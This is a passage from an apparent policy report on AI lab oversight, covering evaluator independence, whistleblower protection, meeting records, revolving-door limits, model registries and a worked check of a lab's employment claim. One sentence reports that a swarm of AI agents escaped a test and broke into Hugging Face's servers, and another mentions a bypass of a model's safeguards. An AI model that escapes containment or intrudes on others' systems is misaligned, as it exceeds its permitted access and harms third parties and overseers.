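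The government could further reduce the evaluator's dependence on labs by choosing the evaluator, setting its terms and paying it from a fee on labs. A lab could then object to an evaluator but not dismiss it. Competing labs might also accept common terms, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of their internal AI agents for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A government-appointed evaluator would take longer to set up. Officials might also choose one that suited their own purposes, so the evaluator should be free to publish criticism of the government as well.

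### Insiders

Employees often know about a problem before evaluators do, but the law may not protect them if they speak. CSET points out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worry AI researchers are legal. It proposes a secure line for employees to report to a body such as CAISI that a company has broken its public commitments or threatened national security. It also proposes protecting these employees from retaliation and possibly paying them. Under American securities law, whistleblowers already receive 10–30% of what the government collects when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

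A case from the New York Fed shows why the wording matters. Beim had recommended hiring people who would speak up, and in 2011 the bank hired a lawyer, Carmen Segarra, to examine Goldman Sachs. The bank dismissed her after seven months. She said it did so because she refused to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed denied that this was the reason. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding whose account was true, partly because the supervisory guidance she relied on was not a law or regulation. Employees of AI labs would face the same difficulty if they reported that a company had ignored a voluntary safety commitment.

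California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act. The act would not protect an economist who found that a product was eliminating jobs, and its list of recipients omits private evaluators such as METR.

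On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which gives both sides, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the researchers had disclosed.

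Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after a swarm of its agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

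Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. A company must be able to discipline staff who leak secrets, and some rules still apply when staff talk to an evaluator. OpenAI could strengthen its case by describing in general terms which policy the researchers broke and how. Without that, colleagues who deal with METR can't tell what would get them fired, and the cautious ones will say less. The same could happen when OpenAI's staff talk to CAISI or AISI.

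Before an evaluation starts, the lab and the evaluator could agree on a written protocol that lists the subjects staff may discuss freely and names a person to rule on doubtful cases within a day. The lab would also promise not to punish anyone for an honest disclosure to the evaluator that follows the protocol. This protects secrets about as well as silence does, because the evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement. However, the lab can still sideline an employee for a disclosure and give another reason.

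### Publication and records

Officials who plan to publish what they learn have to ask clearer questions, and outsiders can then correct their mistakes. CSET thinks labs should publish how they intend their models to behave, along with enough evidence about risks for outside experts to form their own opinions. It also wants the public to know who has access to the most powerful capabilities, such as hacking and military strategy.

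The exceptions to disclosure should be narrow enough to list. They would cover unrepaired software flaws, instructions for causing harm, personal data and real trade secrets, but not information that is merely embarrassing. Each exception could have an end date, after which an official would have to give a fresh reason for secrecy. For example, the details of a software flaw might stay secret until most users had installed the repair, while its existence and the date the lab reported it could be published earlier. Someone has to review all this material, and a mistake could help attackers. But a short public summary would usually be enough, and little information on subjects such as employment needs to be secret.

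Keeping records of meetings is much easier. The US Federal Communications Commission already has a workable rule for many of its proceedings. Anyone who argues a case to its officials in person must file a summary within two business days, and can ask to keep confidential parts out of the public copy. If a lab's chief executive briefed a minister under such a rule, rivals, unions and researchers could read the executive's claims and reply before the minister acted.

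The person who writes such a summary has an obvious reason to make it bland, so an official who attended should check it and add anything important that is missing, including any request the company made. If a company forecast job losses and asked for a contract in the same meeting, the summary would then record both. Informal phone calls would still go unrecorded unless officials faced a real penalty for leaving them out.

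### Limits on changing sides

Banking law already limits the riskiest job moves from regulators to industry. Under a 2004 US law, a senior examiner who spent at least two of their last 12 months supervising a particular bank may not take pay from that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. A similar rule for CAISI would stop the lead tester of OpenAI's models from going straight to OpenAI, but they could still work for most other employers.

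A one-year ban on officials taking jobs at AI labs may be too short, because a lab can promise a job and wait, but longer bans discourage recruits. A reasonable compromise would be one year for testers and two years for people who negotiate agreements or make final decisions, with public money to cover part of their lost salary. Officials would also have to declare any job talks immediately and stop working on matters involving that company.

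A researcher who joins an agency from a lab may still own shares in the lab, which can be hard to sell if the company is private. Until they no longer own the shares, they should stay out of cases involving the lab or its direct rivals, since a harsh finding about a rival could raise the shares' value.

### Legal duties behind voluntary sharing

A lab can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement just when it has worse news to report. A small set of legal duties prevents this by setting a minimum that the lab must share, while leaving it free to share more.

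*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a modest version, in which developers would have to enter each frontier model in a confidential national register before releasing it. The entry would include information such as the model's size, the computing power and data behind it, its security, and the results of any evaluations by the developer. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. The register would not license models or set standards for them. A developer that failed to register a model would be fined a percentage of its annual turnover. Businesses could use only registered models, which might give developers an even stronger incentive to register.

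Other industries have had to register with governments for years. The EU requires companies to register chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and the US requires registration of food facilities, medical devices and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Inspectors check what those laboratories declare. McKernon and colleagues use these examples to argue that AI developers face unusually light duties. That was more clearly true in 2024 than it is now, because California and the EU have since adopted reporting laws.

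A register would mainly help officials notice models they have not been briefed on. If a lab registered four models and briefed the government on three, officials could ask about the fourth. But this proposal applies only once a model is publicly released, so it would miss models that a lab uses only internally. Extending it to those models would be more intrusive, though a notice stating only that a model exists, its computing power and its date of first use would reveal few trade secrets.

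### Do duties and publicity drive out candour?

The usual objection to legally required reporting is that people speak freely only in private and without fear of penalties. When a report is required by law, lawyers write it and disclose as little as they can. A lab might even run fewer tests to avoid having bad results to report. The FAA's first attempt to collect reports of near misses supports the objection, since pilots did not want to admit mistakes to their regulator.

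Experience in Denmark suggests that a duty to report need not silence people if the law also protects them. In 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report incidents, with a possible penalty for failing to do so, and gave them confidentiality and protection from punishment for what they reported. Peter Nørbjerg, who worked in Danish air traffic control, recorded that the service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Any increase in actual incidents was surely far too small to explain the rise. Because the duty and the protection arrived together, we can't separate their effects using these figures.

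Labs could have a similar arrangement. The law would require reports of serious incidents and punish concealment. If a lab voluntarily reported something else, such as a near miss or a failed safeguard, officials could not use the report itself to fine the lab. They could still act on the danger and penalise misconduct they learned about in another way. This protection should not extend to lawsuits by victims, or a company could escape liability for harm by reporting it first.

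Unpredictable consequences probably discourage candour more than clear duties do. Axios reports that Amazon had flagged a way of bypassing the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models before the government imposed export controls in June 2026. Officials and companies had no agreed scale for rating the severity of such weaknesses. One person familiar with the events told Axios that a standard scale might have prevented the controls. Without such a scale, a company that finds a moderate weakness can't be sure whether reporting it will lead to a product being shut down.

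Public criticism has not yet ended Anthropic's cooperation with METR. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in October, five months after METR publicly called the company's evidence inadequate. This is only one company, and it wanted to show at the time that outside evaluation could work. If Korbak's account is correct, OpenAI's dismissals are evidence to the contrary. Still, officials have little reason to accept in advance that a lab will stop talking to them if they publish what it says about itself.

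### Checking one claim

Suppose a lab tells a labour ministry that its AI customer service agent now resolves 70% of enquiries without human help, and that "our customers have not cut staff". The example is invented, but an official could follow the same steps with a real claim.

The official should start by splitting the claim in two. On usage, which the lab can observe, its likely bias is to exaggerate, because a high figure helps sales. On jobs, which it can't, it may want to be reassuring. The official then asks the lab for:

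- the definition of "resolved", and whether it includes callers who gave up
- the results for every customer over the past year, including those that stopped using the agent
- the number of customers behind the statement about staff, and how the lab chose them
- anything it has told investors or customers about savings on staff
- any internal analysis that reached a different answer.

The lab replies that "resolved" means the customer did not call back within a day. The figure falls from 70% to 58% when callers who hung up are excluded. The lab also explains that the statement about staff came from interviews with 40 satisfied customers, out of 400 customers in total.

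Next the official goes to people who don't depend on the lab. With the customers' consent, the national statistics office matches all 400 to their payroll records and picks similar firms that don't use the agent. The official also interviews 20 customers chosen at random, a trade union and two companies that run call centres for others.

| Firms | Service staff a year ago | Service staff now | Change |
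|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 customers in the lab's briefing | 10,000 | 10,100 | +1% |
| All 400 customers | 50,000 | 46,000 | −8% |
| Similar firms that don't use the agent | 80,000 | 76,000 | −5% |

The lab's statement was true of the 40 firms it had asked, but its customers as a whole cut 8% of their service staff. The similar firms cut 5%, perhaps because business was slow, so the agent seems to account for at most about 3 points of the fall, or 1,500 of 50,000 jobs. Even this is uncertain, since firms that already planned cuts may have been the most likely to buy the agent. The payrolls also leave out contractors' employees. If the call centre companies report that these same customers have cancelled contracts, the true loss could be much larger.

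The ministry should publish the lab's original claim and its date, the definition of "resolved", the table, the method and the lab's reply. It should also list any questions the lab refused to answer. It should leave out customer names and any total that would reveal one firm's figures. It should repeat the match six months later, because firms may wait for a contract to end or for staff to leave before cutting jobs.
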